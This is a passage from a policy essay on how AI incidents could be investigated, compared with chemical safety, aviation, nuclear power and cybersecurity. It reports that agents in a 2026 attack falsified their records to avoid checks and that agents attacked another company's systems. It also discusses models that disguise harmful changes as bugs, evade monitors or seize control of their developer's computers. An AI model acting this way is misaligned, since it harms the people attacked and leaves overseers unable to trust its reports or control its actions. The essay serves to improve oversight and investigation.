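A sensible timetable would be a factual report within two weeks, a first account of the causes within about three months, and a slower study of management decisions after that. Investigators should also state the conditions under which each finding holds, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for audits. If an incident depended on agents sharing a software library, the finding should lapse when the developer removes the library.

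The investigator should also turn each incident into a test that the developer must run on later models. A recommendation to fit a valve at a chemical plant can be closed once the company has fitted it. But retraining can bring back an old behaviour, so a recommendation about a model should stay open until several of its successors have passed the test.

### The details are easier to misuse

Incident details are easier to misuse in AI than in chemical processing. Anyone with a user account can try a published trick on an AI model, but an explanation of how a furnace exploded is of little use to someone without a furnace. Trade secrets are also harder to leave out. A chemical company can recommend a better valve without revealing how it makes its product, but the lesson of an AI incident may be about the training method itself.

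A central collection of such details would attract thieves. The experts Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system itself. Attackers have already targeted investigators such as METR, which disclosed two security incidents in 2026. They stole a key to public AI models and later probed METR's public systems, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

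This is a good reason to limit what investigators keep, but a poor reason to exclude them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the hackers they hire to test their security. Investigators can read the most sensitive records at the developer's offices and take away only their conclusions. No single database should hold details of every lab's unfixed flaws, even if this slows research across labs.

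### An agent can hide what it did

Unlike chemical equipment, AI agents can deliberately hide problems from inspectors. Wet insulation hid the corrosion on the ammonia pipe described in the December 2025 Beacon, whereas some of the agents in the July attack falsified their records because they expected someone to check them.

Chemical investigators deal with concealment too, because people lie and companies lose documents. They check witnesses' accounts against one another and against physical evidence, and AI investigators can do something similar with logs that the AI agent cannot access. Concealment by agents has also been crude so far.

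The greater danger is that the cases investigators see will become less representative. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* predicts that a capable model with bad aims will act in ways that let it plausibly deny those aims, for instance by making a harmful change that looks like an ordinary bug. Investigators would then learn mostly from clumsy or confused agents. Developers who train models until the known kinds of misbehaviour disappear from the logs might also select for models that hide it better.

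Investigators of AI systems therefore can't wait for incidents as the CSB does. They should start some investigations with a random sample of a model's ordinary work, and others by planting an opportunity for the model to cheat. Nobody should treat a fall in reported incidents as proof of safety unless the same monitoring also catches most of the planted cases.

### The first severe accident may be the last

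Aviation became safe partly by learning from many crashes. *Book Review* (Downer, 2017), a piece on how airlines learn from near misses, reports 51 fatal commercial aeroplane accidents in 1929, roughly one for every million miles flown. The chemical industry also survived its worst accidents, and changed its practices after Flixborough and Bhopal. People who expect AI to become much more powerful argue that this method fails if the first severe accident kills a large share of humanity or leaves people unable to regain control, because nobody could then carry out the recommendations.

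There is no direct evidence of how likely AI is to cause an accident that the industry could not survive. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, write that powerful AI without safeguards could cause "potentially irreversible harms", and that experts disagree about the probability. They advise governments to use modelling, simulation and adversarial tests as well as evidence of past harm. An industry that relied only on past accidents could not prepare for one of this kind.

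Learning from accidents also requires small accidents to resemble large ones, and even in chemical plants they may not. BP's Texas City refinery had low rates of personal injury before its 2005 explosion, and the CSB later found that those rates had not accurately reflected the danger. Likewise, studying an AI agent that cheats on a test may do little to help investigators predict how a far more capable one would behave if it could seize lasting control of its developer's computers.

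John Downer, who studies how experts judge dangerous technologies, argues more generally in *The Aviation Paradox* (2016) that the success of reliability predictions for airliners does not justify trusting similar predictions for nuclear reactors. Airliners make millions of flights and their designs change slowly, so engineers can use experience to correct their mistakes. The failures that remain, which Downer calls "rational accidents", come from properties or combinations of circumstances that nobody thought to test (*What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, MIT Press Reader). AI has a similar volume of experience, but its models change faster, so most of that experience comes from models less capable than the next one.

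Small incidents can still reveal some causes of a large one. A catastrophe might begin with an open internet connection, a stolen password or a dismissed alert, all of which appeared in incidents in 2026. Suppose half of the risk comes from faults that show up first in smaller incidents, and one in three of those faults leads to a fix at every lab. The risk would then fall by about a sixth. That reduction would be well worth the money, but even perfect investigation would leave half of the risk.

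Learning from accidents can't be the main defence against catastrophe, because a model that behaves well until it is strong enough to cause one would leave no small incidents to investigate. The other differences from chemical safety don't rule out a workable system for investigating incidents and sharing lessons, although that system could also fail if agents learned to deceive every monitor.

Developers need a separate process for deciding whether to build or use a more capable model. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes one candidate, "affirmative safety", in which a developer must show beforehand that certain risks are below a set limit. A developer can't prove this from a lack of incidents, although incident reports can disprove it.

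### What is easier with AI

Investigators of AI incidents also have some advantages over chemical investigators. An explosion can destroy instruments and kill witnesses, whereas an AI developer can record every command an agent gives and often its reasoning. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to capture an attack that someone prepares gradually.

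Investigators can also rerun an agent, which they cannot do with a burst tank. But *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cautions that the ability to reproduce an incident is "far from given". For example, the agent may have used a live website that has since changed. Investigators could have another AI model imitate the website's replies, but they would have to check that the imitation had not changed the agent's behaviour.

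Fixes can also spread much faster in AI than in chemical processing. A refinery may have to buy a valve and wait for a shutdown to fit it, while a developer can change the permissions of every agent on its own servers within hours. The main exception is models that people download and run themselves. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that controls that depend on a provider's platform are less effective for these models, so a fix may never reach those copies.

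Finally, there are only a few frontier AI developers, whereas thousands of American facilities handle hazardous chemicals. The small number makes it easier to spread a lesson, but one company that refuses to adopt it can leave a large part of the industry unprotected.

### Which industry is the closer model?

Other industries share some of these features:

- **Aviation** has settled codes, many small failures to study and well-protected reporters, but its machines change slowly and don't deceive anyone.
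- **Nuclear power** has few operators and accidents too severe for trial and error, but engineers understand its physics well and use the same reactors for decades.
- **Cybersecurity** has fast-changing products, dangerous details and intruders who delete logs, but its reports usually assume a clear attacker and victim, as Pustozerova and colleagues observe.

That last assumption fits the July attack poorly, because OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face and was also one of their victims.

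Ansari considers aviation the most informative model for incident-reporting infrastructure, while warning that no industry maps neatly onto AI. That seems right, but a different industry is the better model for some of the other jobs:

| Job | Closest model | What to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting reports from staff | Aviation | Protection for the person who reports, and a recipient who cannot punish them |
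| Investigating a serious incident | Aviation | Company experts help with the facts but don't write the conclusions |
| Putting pressure on a weak developer | Nuclear power | Regular visits by peers, with grades that other chief executives see |
| Deciding whether to start something dangerous | Nuclear power | The developer has to make the case for safety first |
| Handling flaws that attackers could use | Cybersecurity | Private warnings, then publication after a deadline |
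| Telling engineers what to check | Chemical safety | A free one-page bulletin |

The CSB remains a good model for a small public investigator that cannot fine anyone. Its greatest weakness as a model for AI is that it normally begins its work after the damage has been done.

### Does investigation distract from prevention?

After the July attack, some politicians asked first for stronger controls. An August article from the Office of Rep. Lieu, *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), called for a way to shut models down. In September, state lawmakers from California, New York and Illinois asked the leading developers to agree on an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

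Neither proposal rules out investigation, but someone who puts prevention first could reasonably see it as a distraction. Skilled people would spend months explaining a failure while developers continued to train new models. Each report would end with a list of repairs, which could make a dangerous activity look manageable. A company could point to its cooperation with investigators as a reason to carry on. Someone who thinks developers should pause would then see the investigation as helping to justify work that ought to stop.

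The worry about staff is fairly weak. Three outsiders spent six days at OpenAI, and even a permanent team of 25 would be small compared with the industry. A kill switch also depends on knowledge from investigators. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack on Hugging Face until a week after it was over, so it would not have known at the time what to switch off.

The worry about false reassurance is much stronger, because an investigator has no power to stop the work and may take months to report. Aviation deals with this by separating the decision to ground aircraft from the investigation. In 2019, regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes, while investigators were still establishing the causes. An AI developer should likewise have to stop the affected work at once after an incident above a set severity, and a regulator should use the investigators' findings to decide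 when it can restart. If the investigators can't explain what happened, the work should stay stopped. That could be very expensive because a model's behaviour is so hard to explain, so the severity threshold would have to be high.
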